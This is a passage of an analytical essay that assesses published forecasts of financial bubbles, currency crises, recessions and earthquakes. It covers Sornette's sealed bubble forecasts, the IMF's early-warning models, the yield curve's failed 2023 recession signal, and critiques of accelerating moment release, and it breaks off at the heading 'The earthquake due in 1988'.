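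They wrote each forecast in a document and published only its digital fingerprint, a string of characters computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file at all. A public archive recorded the date. The group kept the forecasts themselves secret to avoid legal liability and any effect on the market. It fixed three forecasts in this way on 2 November 2009, added a fourth on 23 December and opened all four on 3 May 2010. (ETH Zurich's press release, also titled *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, gives 23 November for the first three, but the documents are dated 2 November.)

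| Asset | 60% window | 90% window | What the researchers reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil's Ibovespa share index | 27 Oct to 29 Nov 2009 | 19 Oct to 17 Dec 2009 | Growth gave way to a plateau; an 11% fall came about two weeks after the wider window closed |
| Merrill Lynch index of euro corporate bonds | 27 Oct 2009 to 16 Jan 2010 | 11 Oct 2009 to 9 Feb 2010 | Growth had already slowed one to two months before publication |
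| Gold | 5 Nov 2009 to 25 Feb 2010 | 13 Oct 2009 to 7 Sep 2010 | Fell 11% in 20 days and 13% in 68 days, then levelled off |
| Cotton futures | 31 Dec 2009 to 16 Mar 2010 | 5 Dec 2009 to 9 Apr 2010 | Fell 12% in 32 days, then rebounded; bubble still under way |

All four 90% windows opened two to three weeks before the group sealed the forecast. A forecaster can reasonably say that the break may already have happened, but a break before the sealing date can't count as a successful prediction. About a quarter of Brazil's 90% window had passed by that date.

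The gold price turned well inside the 60% window, which makes gold look like the clearest success. But that window covered 112 of the 176 days between the sealing of the forecast and the last price in the evaluation, so a turn on a randomly chosen day would have landed in it 64% of the time. The 90% window was almost eleven months long and covered the entire test period, so a turn at any time before the forecast was unsealed would have counted.

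Brazil is the most informative case because it had the narrowest 90% window. The largest fall came outside the window, but the researchers counted the forecast as a success on two other measures. The share of the previous 90 days on which the index rose peaked at 65% in the middle of the window, then dropped to around 50%. A growth rate smoothed over spans of 120 and 180 days also fell to nearly zero. Measures that average over three to six months can't reliably place a change inside an eight-week window. The index did change from fast growth to a plateau, but the date of the change is uncertain.

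The bonds' growth slowed from 20% to 9.1% a year in August or September 2009, before the forecast, and their largest later fall was 0.7%. Sornette and colleagues accepted that the bubble had already ended when they announced it, and said this became clear only with six more months of data. The evidence for a bubble had been weak from the start, with acceptable fits in only 11 of the 619 windows they tried, compared with 69 of 212 for Brazil and 118 of 417 for gold. They had since developed a "bubble index" that would have kept them from choosing the bonds. It may be an improvement, but they designed it after seeing the outcome.

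Whether the cotton forecast succeeded depends on the definition of a hit. The price fell 12% in the middle of the forecast window, and the researchers wrote that the window had correctly predicted the fall but that the bubble had not ended. They called the result a "partial success (or failure)" and suggested that they had detected a "baby" bubble inside a larger one. Since the second hypothesis concerns the end of a bubble, a fall that doesn't end it is a miss. The fall was also no larger than others in the previous year, so a forecaster with no theory could have expected one of that size.

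These disagreements were possible because nobody had said in advance what would count as a success. Sornette and colleagues admitted that "one would have liked in principle to state a precise definition of successes". They had also left the chance level in their second hypothesis "to be quantified". On a strict reading, the forecasts include one reasonable hit with a wide window (gold), one debatable hit (Brazil) and two misses.

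The press release gave a more favourable account, reporting that all four assets had changed regime within the forecast window or shortly before it. In it, Sornette said that if the group could prove itself right, "the textbooks will have to be rewritten". In Swissinfo's *Test may burst myth around financial bubbles*, Silvio Borner, an economist at Basel University, agreed that standard models had failed in the financial crisis but found this claim "quite daring". He also objected that an investor who knows an asset is in a bubble can still lose everything by betting against it too early.

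Gold and cotton illustrate his point. Gold did fall from its late-2009 peak, by at most 13%, but then resumed its rise. CoinNews' *The (Crystal) Ball Is In Your Court* (2010) put gold's gain for 2010 at roughly 29%, so the price finished that year at least 12% above the top of the supposed bubble. Cotton gained 92% in 2010, according to RCM Alternatives' *Palladium (+95%), Sugar (+92%) top 2010 commodities performers*.

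### Seven forecasts, then 27

In the second instalment of *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2010) used prices up to 12 May 2010 to diagnose bubbles in seven assets, and published the fingerprint on 31 May. They gave no end date for cotton, gold and oil, all priced in Swiss francs, but gave these windows for the other four.

| Asset | 60% window, 2010 | 90% window, 2010 |
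|---|---|---|
| Palladium, in Swiss francs | 5 June to 5 July | 16 May to 22 July |
| Platinum, in Swiss francs | 2 June to 4 August | 23 May to 16 September |
| NASDAQ share index | 5 July to 12 August | 28 May to 19 August |
| FTSE EPRA US property index | 18 May to 16 July | 13 May to 22 August |

Again, all four of the wider windows had opened before the fingerprint appeared. The group put its evaluation on its website in November, and the updated paper repeats the windows without any scores. In dollars, palladium finished 2010 up 96% and platinum up 20%. Annual gains can't show what happened within a two- or three-month window, but palladium's gain makes it hard to see July 2010 as the lasting end of a bubble in that metal.

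In the much larger third instalment, *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010) named 27 bubbles in share indices, single companies, commodities and one exchange rate, and gave end windows for 25 of them. They used prices up to 10 November 2010, uploaded the fingerprint on 12 November and released the document on 2 May 2011. This time they published scores of 1, 0 or −1 for each asset, which they called "somewhat subjective". The diagnosis of a bubble received a 1 for 24 of the 27 assets and a −1 for none. The end windows received a 1 in at least 15 of the 25 cases and a −1 in at least three (Taiwan's share index, Starbucks and the equipment firm United Rentals).

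This instalment is the best evidence for the method, with 15 or more successes out of 25. But the assets did not move independently. The researchers marked about 20 of the 25 as having had a major correction within three days of 10 November, so the 25 forecasts are closer to a few trials, or even one, than to 25 separate ones.

The timing adds a second difficulty. In 23 of the 25 cases the 90% window had opened by 10 November, the last day of data. A correction that began on that day or soon after would therefore fall inside almost every window, and part of it may have happened before the group uploaded the fingerprint on 12 November. The method still deserves some credit, because a group picking assets at random would have been lucky to publish its largest list just as most of the assets on it turned. Lists made the same way in several other months would show how much of this was luck.

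### Hits and misses outside the experiment

The two successes that Yan and colleagues presented, the oil peak of July 2008 and the Shanghai fall of August 2009, predate the experiment. The group had posted a note titled "The Chinese equity bubble: ready to burst" in July 2009, so the Shanghai forecast was public beforehand. Swissinfo also reported a correct forecast in 1999 that Japan's Nikkei index would recover by the end of the year. The National reported another apparent success, in which the group's Financial Crisis Observatory posted a note that the American S&P 500 index, after gaining 8.3% in four weeks, "will soon correct", and markets began to slide within hours. The note gave no deadline, though, and did not say how large a fall would count.

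The forecast for the US market after 2002 is the clearest public failure. At the end of August 2002, Sornette and Wei-Xing Zhou fitted the falling S&P 500 with an "anti-bubble" formula, a mirror image of the usual one, with oscillations that slow down over time. They forecast a recovery until the end of 2002, followed later by a further decline. In March 2003 they reported in *The US 2000-2003 Market Descent* that the recovery had come but that they had missed the severe drop after it, which they attributed to the approaching war with Iraq. They stood by their forecast that the market would rise somewhat and then resume its descent, and asked readers to judge it over the period to summer 2004. US shares instead rose strongly in 2003 and kept rising in 2004. Swissinfo lists the forecast as wrong.

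Anders Johansen, who had helped to invent the method, was among the critics of that forecast. He objected that Sornette and Zhou had added a second oscillation to the formula and no longer required m to be below 1. They replied that the second oscillation had a sound theoretical basis, and that limits on m did little to identify bubbles, so it was better to "let the data speak". Eight years later, Sornette's group defended the same limit on m, this time for rising markets, as a check that a fit made financial sense. Both positions are arguable, but adding oscillations or relaxing limits makes it easier to fit a curve to prices that contain no signal.

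Forecasts published before the outcome thus include several hits and at least one bad miss. Brée and Joseph cite a 1999 review that found two such forecasts, one right and one wrong. These cases don't give a hit rate because there is no full list of forecasts. The three instalments of the experiment avoid this problem so, despite their flaws, they are better evidence than the famous cases.

### The replication dispute

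The first detailed criticism came from the economist James Feigenbaum in 2001. He tested whether the oscillations were statistically detectable in US share prices before the crash of October 1987. He could not reject their presence using all the data before the crash, but he could after removing the last year. Sornette and Johansen answered that it is naive to study a critical point after throwing away the data closest to it. Their reply is reasonable in physical terms, since the signal should be strongest near the end. But it implies that the oscillations may be of no use more than a year ahead, so the method would at best give late warnings.

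Sornette and Johansen then ran their own test of the method on the Hong Kong market from 1980 to 1999 and found nine alarms. Five to seven of these preceded large declines, depending on whether falls of 15% and 20% count as large, and the other two to four were false. The method missed a fall of about 25% in 1990. They divided the 20 years into 120 two-month periods, assumed six crashes, and calculated that nine alarms placed at random would have about a one in 260,000 chance of catching five of them. Adding five more missed crashes raised the chance to only one in 4,000.

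The arithmetic is correct and accounts for how rare crashes are, but it assumes that the alarm rule was fixed without knowledge of when the crashes came. Sornette and Johansen had already studied Hong Kong's crashes, and Brée and Joseph describe the accepted ranges for m and ω as chosen after the event, so the odds overstate the evidence.

In 2003 Graf von Bothmer and Meister fitted the model to three-year windows of the Dow Jones index from 1912 to 2000. They kept only fits in which the hazard rate stayed positive, as a probability must, and ω lay between 7 and 13. A crash followed within a year of 229 windows, and this rule flagged 65 of them, a hit rate of 28%. In 2006 Chang and Feigenbaum did not find that the model explained daily price changes before the 1987 crash better than a random walk, in which each day's change is unpredictable. This did not surprise Brée and Joseph, because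 the formula describes the level of prices over months and Chang and Feigenbaum had tested it on daily changes.

*A Consistent Model of 'Explosive' Financial Bubbles With Mean-Reversing Residuals* (Lin, Ren and Sornette, 2009) proposed a variant that requires the gap between the price and the fitted curve to tend to close, instead of wandering like a random walk. It reported few false alarms, on the grounds that all five bubbles it identified in the S&P 500 between 1950 and 2008 came before well-known crashes. Brée and colleagues checked this by defining a crash as a fall of more than 15% within 12 weeks, which gives 12 crashes in the period. Only two of the five bubbles, in 1987 and 1998, came before one of them. The other three supposed crashes, in 1994, 1997 and 1999, did not qualify. By this definition, the variant caught two of the 12 crashes, and three of its five alarms were false.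 A different definition might give a better result, but the original claim did not state one.

Brée and Joseph made the most thorough attempt to repeat the early work. They defined a crash on the Hang Seng index as a fall of 25% within 60 weekdays of a peak that was higher than every price in the previous year. This gave 11 crashes between 1970 and 2008, including one in 1981 that the original studies had left out for no clear reason. The best-fitting curves had m and ω in the accepted ranges before seven of the 11. Two of the 11 crashes came after the early studies. The 2000 crash didn't fit, but the one after October 2007 did, and Brée and Joseph noted that the method could have predicted it.

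Brée and Joseph also found a contradiction between the formula and its justification. If investors need growing compensation for a growing risk, the expected price must always rise during a bubble, but in 18 of the 30 published cases the fitted curve fell for part of the time. Sornette and colleagues had already responded to this criticism, which appeared in an earlier version of the paper. They called it "well taken and convincing" and suggested that some bubbles meet the rising-price condition and others don't. On that view, the formula can still describe bubbles, but the herding argument no longer explains most of the published cases.

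A more general problem is that the theory can be used to excuse almost any false alarm or missed crash. It allows for bubbles that end without a crash, so a warning may have been correct even if no crash followed. Sornette and colleagues also limit the method to crashes that develop within the market and exclude those triggered by outside news. Johansen and Sornette studied 49 exceptional market falls and put 25 in the first group and 22 in the second. The distinction is reasonable, since some crashes surely do have outside causes, but researchers usually classify crashes after the event and could easily put one that came without a warning in the second group.

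### How often steep rises end in crashes

Greenwood, Shleifer and You, economists who were not involved in the dispute, provided a simple forecast for comparison in *Bubbles for Fama* (2019). They searched US data from 1926 to 2014 for industries whose shares had at least doubled in two years and had beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of the 40 cases they found, the shares then crashed, meaning they fell by 40% or more at some point within the next two years. The chance of a crash was about one in five after a rise of 50% relative to the market, and about four in five after a rise of 150%.

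This is a demanding null model. It includes the run-ups that did not crash, which avoids selection on the outcome, and it needs only a price series and a simple rule. A forecaster who warned of a crash after every doubling would have been right 53% of the time. A log-periodic fit would have to beat that rate on the same run-ups, or date the crash more precisely, to justify its seven parameters. The Financial Bubble Experiment papers contain no such comparison, and the falls of 11% to 13% that they counted are much more common than falls of 40%.

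Greenwood, Shleifer and You also found that average returns after these run-ups were not unusually low, because the industries that kept rising offset those that crashed. An investor could therefore be right that crash risk had risen and still gain nothing by selling, which is close to Borner's objection.

### Slowing down before crashes

Critical slowing down, the other main warning sign, has performed no better in markets. Guttal, Raghavendra, Goel and Hoarau looked for it in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* (2016), using three US and two European share indices before major crashes of the last century. They found no sign that the markets were recovering more slowly from disturbances. Variance rose before the crashes, but bigger disturbances can also cause that. They concluded that crashes are more likely to be chance jumps than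 the crossing of a critical point. They proposed rising variability as a possible warning but cautioned that it may produce false alarms. Because they chose periods that ended in a crash, their study provides little evidence of how often a crash follows rising variability.

If they are right, the herding argument assumes the wrong kind of regime change, at least for the crashes they studied. Sornette's theory requires the market to become unstable from within. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a market could approach a critical point without any sign of it in daily prices.

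The formula has since been applied outside finance. *When Is Log-Periodic Power-Law Analysis Useful for Predicting Network Collapse?* (2026) tested it on collapsing networks. On artificial data, a check for oscillations rejected every series that had none. It accepted 85% of series when the oscillations were 2% of the size of the main trend, and all of them at 5% or more. On collapses not generated by the formula, the curves fitted poorly and gave no reliable early warning when set to produce no false alarms. Tests for critical slowing down detected three of 12 collapses, and only shortly before they happened. A classifier trained on labelled examples detected all 12 with no false alarms, though a method trained on one kind of collapse may not recognise another.

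The paper attributes the failure to the small number of oscillations in the data, and market data often contain too few as well. With ω at 6.36, a forecaster who has 240 days of prices, 60 days before the bubble ends, has seen about 1.6 oscillations. Ordinary price movements can easily produce that many by chance.

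## Currency crises and recessions

In a currency crisis, investors rush to sell a country's money, and its central bank must either let the currency fall or spend foreign reserves to hold it up. Mexico had one in December 1994, and Thailand's crisis of July 1997 spread across East Asia within months. After Mexico's crisis, economists built models to warn of future ones. From 1999, staff at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in trouble, tracked several of these models in real time. This record is fuller than the one for stock market bubbles because it also includes the months without crises.

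### The signals method

The best known of these models is the signals method, which Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart set out in *Leading indicators of currency crises*. It follows 15 monthly statistics, including exports, share prices and foreign reserves. When one of them crosses its threshold, that counts as a signal that a crisis may follow within 24 months. Each threshold is the same percentile for every country, but it is calculated from the country's own history, so its value differs between countries. If the threshold for credit growth is the 80th percentile, for example, a country gets a signal whenever its credit growth is among the highest 20% of its own readings.

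The researchers set the threshold at the percentile with the lowest noise-to-signal ratio, which is the false alarm rate divided by the hit rate, both counted in months. An indicator with a ratio of 1 is useless, since it gives signals as often in quiet times as before crises.

The best single indicator is the real exchange rate, which measures how expensive a country's goods are compared with foreign goods. A currency far above its trend hurts exporters and encourages investors to bet that it will fall. In *Early Warning System*, Goldstein, Kaminsky and Reinhart (2000) applied the method to 87 currency crises and found that this indicator had a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.22. A crisis followed within two years of 62% of its signals, compared with about 27% of all months.

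If 269 of 1,000 months precede a crisis and the indicator signals in a quarter of them, it gives 67 correct signals. A ratio of 0.22 means it also signals in 5.5% of the other 731 months, which adds 40 false alarms. So 67 of 107 signals are correct, or 63%, which matches the published figure apart from rounding.

Suppose a looser threshold gave signals in half of the pre-crisis months and 20% of the quiet ones. It would catch twice as many pre-crisis months, but the researchers would reject it because its ratio would be 0.4. Minimising the ratio tends to favour strict thresholds that miss many pre-crisis months, however much a missed crisis costs.

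Kaminsky later combined the indicators into one score, weighting each signal by the inverse of its ratio. The real exchange rate therefore counts more than three times as much as the terms of trade (the price of exports relative to imports), which had a ratio of 0.74. She turned the score into a probability by counting how often a crisis had followed each value in past data.

### Three models and the crises of 1997

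These figures describe crises that were already in the researchers' data. Berg and Pattillo (1999) ran a harder test in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?* They examined how well models proposed before the Asian crisis would have helped a forecaster in late 1996 predict it. They set the signals method's thresholds using data up to April 1995, because a forecaster in April 1997 could not yet have known whether later signals were right. They then applied the method to 23 countries in each month from May 1995 to December 1996, and counted an alarm whenever the estimated probability of a crisis exceeded 25%.

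| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis within 24 months | 31 | 91 | 122 |
| No crisis | 52 | 286 | 338 |
| Total | 83 | 377 | 460 |

The method gave an alarm in 25% of the months before a crisis and in 15% of other months. A crisis followed 37% of the months with an alarm and 24% of those without one, so the alarms had some predictive value. But always predicting no crisis would have been correct 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the method. When the alarm threshold was raised to a probability of 50%, the method gave only six alarms. Five were correct, but they covered only 4% of the months before crises.

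Berg and Pattillo found that the method beat guessing by a statistically significant margin. But a standard test of this kind treats the 460 observations as independent, even though a single crisis in 1997 can make all 20 of a country's months count as pre-crisis. The 122 pre-crisis months could come from as few as seven countries, so the result is less significant than it appears.

The forecasts for individual countries were not much help either. Throughout 1996 the estimated risk stayed above 30% in Brazil and the Philippines, neither of which had a crisis in 1997 by the method's definition. It stayed below 17% in Thailand, where the Asian crisis began, and in Indonesia, which suffered one of the worst crises. Berg and Pattillo ranked all 23 countries by forecast risk, and the ranking explained 28% of the variation in how severe their crises were.

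The other two models did worse. Frankel and Rose estimated the chance of a currency crash from annual data on more than 100 developing countries, and their forecasts were not significantly related to which currencies fell most in 1997. They defined a crash as a fall of at least 25% that also exceeded the previous year's change by at least 10%. No Asian country met that definition in 1997, because the devaluations came too late in the year to show up in annual data.

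Sachs, Tornell and Velasco's equation, which had seven coefficients, explained 69% of the differences in how hard the Mexican crisis hit 20 other countries. When Berg and Pattillo applied it to the Asian crisis of 1997, its most successful version explained 5%. Tornell then published a slightly different version that worked well for 1997 even when he fitted it only to the Mexican crisis. But he had made the changes after seeing the Asian crisis, and the new version did poorly on the crises of 1998.

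Better forecasters are hard to find. Moody's, one of the main credit rating agencies, first turned negative on Thailand in February 1997 and did not downgrade the other Asian crisis countries until the middle of the year or later. Berg and Pattillo concluded that currency crises are predictable, "but not very well". A Federal Reserve paper by Edison, *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, extended the signals method and found that it did fairly well on some of the crises of 1997 and 1998 but had several weaknesses.

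### Forecasts in live use

In *Assessing Early Warning Systems*, Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo (2005) evaluated the models that IMF staff had tracked since 1999, which is the closest this field has come to a prospective test. One of the two long-horizon models did well compared with guesswork, credit ratings and private analysts' risk scores. It was unclear whether the other had any skill. Two short-horizon private-sector models generally performed poorly.

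*International Financial Crises* (2003), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, gives error rates for the IMF's own two models. About 80% of their alarms were false, so the risk of a crisis after an alarm was about 20%, roughly twice the risk of about 9% without one. The models worked reasonably well before Turkey's crisis but failed to predict Argentina's in 2002.

The 80% share of false alarms follows largely from the IMF's alarm thresholds, which were an estimated crisis probability of 15% in the signals model and 23% in the other. Even if an estimate of 20% is exactly right, four out of five alarms at that level will be false. The more serious weakness is that the models could rarely separate high-risk countries from those with almost no risk.

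Banks ran similar models for profit. At a November 2001 forum, whose transcript the IMF published, Peter Garber of Deutsche Bank described the Alarm Clock, which estimated the chance that each of 19 emerging-market currencies would lose 10% or more in the coming month. The bank had used it live since January 2000. In about 20 months it produced 48 alarms, while only six such falls occurred. Garber's account of the error rates was muddled, but his percentages are consistent with the model having caught four of the six falls, which would mean 44 false alarms.

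Even so, the model probably had some skill. Its alarms covered 13% of the observations, and random alarms covering that share would have caught fewer than one of the six falls on average. The bank set its alarm threshold at an estimated probability of only about 2%, the level that would have earned the most money in past data. Garber said that live profits were of about the same order of magnitude as in that data, but he was describing his own employer's product and gave no figures.

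### Which countries suffered in 2008

Rose and Spiegel (2009), in *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, tested whether earlier conditions could explain which countries the financial crisis hurt most. They did not try to explain its timing, which is the hardest part. They tried more than sixty proposed causes, including rising house and share prices, foreign reserves and financial regulation, and could not link most of them to the damage. Searching retrospectively through so many candidates should have made it easy to find something that fitted, so their failure is more informative than a success would have been.

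Rose and Spiegel later wrote in a VoxEU summary that a few links had survived. Countries with looser credit regulation tended to do worse, as did countries with larger current account deficits, meaning they paid more to the rest of the world than they earned from it. Rose and Spiegel then applied the model that fitted 2008 best to the global downturns of 1991 and 2001. Looser credit regulation had been the most robust factor in 2008, but in the earlier downturns it was often associated with better results.

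Individual countries also broke the expected pattern. Credit grew fast before 2008 in Australia, Canada and South Africa, yet they came through the crisis well. Japan, Germany and Portugal suffered badly even though their house prices had been falling.

Bussière's *In Defense of Early Warning Signals* (2013) objects that Rose and Spiegel's measure of the crisis mixed output, share prices, credit ratings and exchange rates, which may have quite different causes. Bussière looked only at pressure on currencies between September and December 2008, using a model that he and Mulder had published in 1999. Its three variables are the current account, currency overvaluation, and the ratio of short-term foreign debt to reserves. Countries that looked weak on these measures came under the most pressure. However, the model badly underestimated the pressure on Malaysia, and it overestimated the pressure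 on Turkey and Hungary.

This is good evidence in one respect, since the model was nine years old when the crisis came. But Bussière decided after the crisis to test his own model. Other economists whose models from the 1990s failed in 2008 had little reason to write a paper about it.

### Recessions that forecasters missed

Recessions are more common than currency crises, so forecasters get more practice at predicting them. The IMF forecasts economic growth for nearly every country twice a year, and GAO compared its year-ahead forecasts with the results for 87 emerging economies from 1991 to 2001. Output fell in 134 cases, and the IMF had forecast a fall in 15 of them, or 11%. Even that figure overstates the IMF's skill at predicting changes, because it was considerably more likely to forecast a recession if the country had been in one the year before.

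The IMF's growth forecasts were least accurate before major financial crises. Before 14 such crises, they averaged growth of 4.4%, but output then fell by an average of 5.7%. For Indonesia in 1998, the IMF forecast growth of 6.2%, but output fell by almost 14%. The IMF replied to GAO that its growth forecasts played a smaller part in anticipating crises than GAO's report implied.

GAO reviewed several studies and found little difference in accuracy between private forecasters and the IMF. Forecasts improved as the date got closer, but they were often no more accurate than assuming that next year would be the same as this year. For the current account, that assumption was more accurate than the IMF's forecasts in more than 75% of the emerging economies and in six of the seven large industrial ones.

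Forecasters miss recessions partly because they usually publish a single growth figure. Output fell in roughly 14% of the cases that GAO studied, so growth was nearly always the safer guess. An economist who thinks the chance of a recession has doubled to 28% will still forecast growth, and the published figure won't show the higher risk. A forecast that states a probability would show it, and the most closely watched one in the United States is based on the bond market.

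### The yield curve

The yield curve compares the interest rates on government debt of different lengths. Investors usually demand a higher rate to lend for ten years than for three months. The curve is inverted when the short rate is higher.

The ten-year rate is roughly the average of the short rates that investors expect over the ten years, plus a little for risk. If the short rate is 5% today and investors expect it to drop to 3% after a year and stay there, the average is 3.2%, well below 5%. Central banks usually cut rates when the economy weakens, so forecasters tend to read an inverted curve, with short rates above long ones, as a sign that investors expect a recession. An inversion may also harm the economy directly, because banks borrow at short rates and lend at long ones, and have less reason to lend when the gap closes.

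The US yield curve's record looked excellent until recently. Based on monthly averages of the ten-year and three-month rates, the curve inverted about 5 to 18 months before each of the eight recessions between 1969 and 2020. Some other pairs of rates also inverted in 1966, when growth slowed but no recession followed.

Much of that record is retrospective, though. The economist Campbell Harvey drew attention to the relation in a 1986 dissertation, and only four of the eight recessions came after it. One of those was the pandemic recession of 2020. The usual count includes it as a hit because the curve had inverted in 2019, but bond investors were not predicting a pandemic at the time.

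The Federal Reserve Bank of New York uses the gap between ten-year and three-month Treasury rates to publish a monthly probability that the US will be in recession twelve months later. The yield curve inverted again in October 2022, and by May 2023 the probability for May 2024 had reached about 71%, the highest since the early 1980s. Before the previous four recessions, the probability had peaked at roughly 30% to 50%. After May 2023, it stayed mostly near or above 50% until the autumn of 2024.

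Most economists also expected a recession. In October 2022, respondents to a *Wall Street Journal* survey put the chance of one within a year at 63% on average, and a Bloomberg Economics model estimated it at 100%.

No recession followed, and the US economy grew by almost 3% in both 2023 and 2024. The yield curve returned to its normal shape in December 2024, so the last forecasts made during the long inversion expired at the end of 2025, with the economy still growing. A recession in 2026 would count towards the forecasts made in 2025, when the probability was back to roughly 30%. Whether one began in 2026 will not be known for some time, because the committee that dates US recessions often announces them many months late.

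A probability of 71% leaves a 29% chance of no recession, so this one miss doesn't refute the model. But the forecast for May 2024 scored much worse than a null model that always gives the base rate of about 12%, with a Brier score of 0.50 compared with 0.014. The 24 months of high probabilities count as one failed forecast because they all describe the same inversion. Since Harvey's dissertation, the curve has inverted five times and recessions have followed four times, though a pandemic caused one of those recessions. This record is respectable, but it is too short to support the confidence that "eight out of eight" inspired.

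Bond investors were right that interest rates would fall. The economy hadn't shrunk, but the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began cutting rates in September 2024 because inflation had fallen. An inverted yield curve shows that investors expect lower rates, but it doesn't show why they expect them.

### Why relations fitted to past crises weaken

Forecasting is difficult partly because economic institutions change. Since 2008, large bond purchases by central banks have tended to hold down long-term rates, so the yield curve may now invert when investors are less pessimistic than they were at earlier inversions. Goldstein and colleagues suspect that foreign investment flows were a poor warning sign of currency crises in their data because many of those crises happened in the 1970s, when governments tightly controlled the movement of money across borders.

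There are also few crises to study and many statistics that might explain them. Berg and Pattillo warn that a search through enough variables will "explain" a small set of crises by chance, and write that "we can be confident that future papers will predict past crises." When they tried to reproduce the original study of the signals method, they could not match 14 of its 76 crisis dates, and four of the 12 indicators that had looked useful no longer did. They attribute some of this to revisions in the official data.

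Forecasting models can add an important variable too late, as happened with the ratio of short-term foreign debt to reserves. None of the three models that Berg and Pattillo tested included it. Its importance seemed obvious after the Asian crisis, since Korea's short-term debt had been three times its reserves in mid-1997 and Indonesia's 1.6 times, though Malaysia also had a crisis with a ratio of only about half. Bussière's test suggests that the variable is useful beyond the Asian crisis, because it helped again in 2008, but forecasters needed it in 1996, when they had little reason to look for it.

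Models of this kind may also be unable to capture part of what causes a crisis. According to an article in the IMF's magazine (IMF, 2009), nearly all crises combine an underlying weakness, often a credit or asset price boom, with a specific trigger. The models measure the weakness. In some economic theories, a country can remain vulnerable for years and have a crisis only if enough investors come to expect one. A model could then identify the countries at risk but not predict when a crisis would happen.

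### Warnings that prevent the event

Governments and investors may act on economic forecasts, which can change the outcomes being forecast. Bussière describes an "impossibility theorem", in which governments act on a reliable model's warnings and prevent the crises it predicted, so the model looks wrong. This resembles Goodhart's law, which holds that an indicator stops being useful once policymakers rely on it. Warnings can also cause crises. If a respected institution announces that a currency is in danger, investors may sell it, and the model will look better than it is.

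Bussière doubts that either effect is strong in practice. Both require people to believe the warnings, and trust in these models is low and declines with time since the last crisis. Governments may also believe a warning and do nothing, because raising interest rates or devaluing would lose them support now, while the crisis might not come until their successors are in office. Keeping warnings confidential limits the danger that they will be self-fulfilling, as it did for the sealed forecasts in the Financial Bubble Experiment.

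Some warnings may have prevented the events they predicted, but prevention can't explain all the forecasting failures. Berg and Pattillo calculated the alarms for 1995 and 1996 after the Asian crisis, so no government could have acted on them, and 63% were still false. Prevention also can't explain crises that came without a warning, and most pre-crisis months in their test had no warning.

Anyone who argues that warnings prevented a recession also needs to show what people did in response. In the US, the Federal Reserve was still raising interest rates in July 2023, when the New York Fed's yield-curve model put the chance of a recession at about two in three. If the Fed had been trying to prevent a recession, it would have been cutting rates. The warnings may have made companies and households more cautious, and so made the economy less fragile, but nobody has a good way to measure how much.

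## Earthquake prediction

A forecast doesn't affect whether an earthquake happens, so earthquakes allow a cleaner test than currency crises or recessions, where governments and investors can act on a warning and change the outcome. Seismometers also record thousands of small earthquakes for every large one, and most prediction methods rely on finding a pattern in the small ones.

### Strain release that speeds up

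The plates on either side of a fault move past each other by a few centimetres a year. Where the fault sticks, stress builds until the rock slips. In the 1990s some seismologists began to treat a large earthquake as a critical point for the network of faults around it. In this view, a small rupture early in the buildup of stress soon stops because it reaches rock that is not stressed enough to break. *Risk and return* (Zechar and Zhuang, 2010) describes how distant parts of the network later start to interact, until several faults break together.

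If this is right, the earthquakes around a future large one should become bigger or more frequent beforehand. Seismologists usually measure this with the cumulative Benioff strain, which adds up the square roots of the energies of past earthquakes. One step in magnitude multiplies the energy by about 32 and its square root by 5.6, so a magnitude 6 earthquake adds as much as five or six of magnitude 5. The accelerating moment release hypothesis says that this sum follows

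ε(t) = A + B(t_f − t)^m, with B negative and m between 0 and 1

where t_f is the time of the large earthquake and A is the total at that time. Apart from the oscillations, it is the formula that Sornette's group fits to share prices. With m = 0.3, a region that releases 100 units in the 20 years up to and including the large earthquake releases 19 of them in the first ten years and 41 in the last year.

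Many researchers found that seismicity accelerated before large earthquakes. *Text Classification of the Precursory Accelerating Seismicity Corpus* (2018) collects three decades of papers, including one that reports three cycles of acceleration around San Francisco Bay, ending in the large earthquakes of 1868, 1906 and 1989. The most influential paper, published in 1998 by a team led by David Bowman, compared how well an accelerating curve and a straight line fitted the record before each earthquake. It counted a success when the curve's typical error was at most 70% of the line's. The records before all eight Californian earthquakes of magnitude 6.5 or more since 1950 met this criterion.

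Bowman's team got these results by choosing the size of the region around each earthquake that made the acceleration strongest, and apparently chose the starting date the same way. Hardebeck, Felzer and Michael (2008), in *Improved tests reveal that the accelerating moment release hypothesis is statistically insignificant*, turned this procedure into a fixed search over every radius from 20 to 1,000 km, in steps of 20 km, and every starting year since 1950. For an earthquake in 1992, this gives about 2,000 combinations.

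They then ran the same search for the opposite pattern, a slowdown before the large earthquake, and found it before all eight by the same 70% criterion. The 2004 earthquake off Sumatra shows how both patterns can appear before the same event. Two earthquakes of magnitude 7.9 struck in June 2000. They come near the end of a window that opens around 1980, so the record seems to accelerate, but at the start of a window that opens in 2000, so it seems to slow down.

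Hardebeck and her colleagues also made artificial earthquake catalogues that contained no real acceleration, and searched them in the same way as the real catalogue. The real catalogue showed significantly more acceleration than artificial ones in which earthquakes struck at random times. But real earthquakes cluster, because each one can trigger others. When the artificial catalogues included realistic clustering, the search found as much acceleration in them as in the real catalogue. A cluster can look like acceleration, and it also raises the chance of a large earthquake.

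Bowman's team had also compared its results with artificial catalogues. It found a 50% chance that a single earthquake would pass the test by luck, and calculated the chance that all eight would pass as 0.5⁸, or 1 in 256. That calculation assumes the eight results are independent, but the earthquakes' regions overlap and share many small earthquakes.

A forecaster could avoid this problem by fixing the region and period in advance. Bowman's team had found that the best radius for the region grew with the magnitude of the coming earthquake, which suggested a way to do so. When Hardebeck and colleagues set the region and period by such rules, none of the eight earthquakes passed the test. The link between radius and magnitude also disappeared once the cutoff for excluding small earthquakes no longer rose with the size of the main one.

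Their study is retrospective, and it does not rule out that another version of the idea might work. They tested three later refinements, none of which helped, and left testing any others to the people who proposed them. They also criticized case studies more broadly. An earlier search for changes in the number of small earthquakes before 32 moderate and large ones in California and Japan had found a significant rise before four, a significant fall before three and no significant change before the other 25. Each of the seven changes could have been the subject of a separate paper, but the search tested at the 90% level, which produces a few false positives in any group of 32.

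### The earthquake due in 1988

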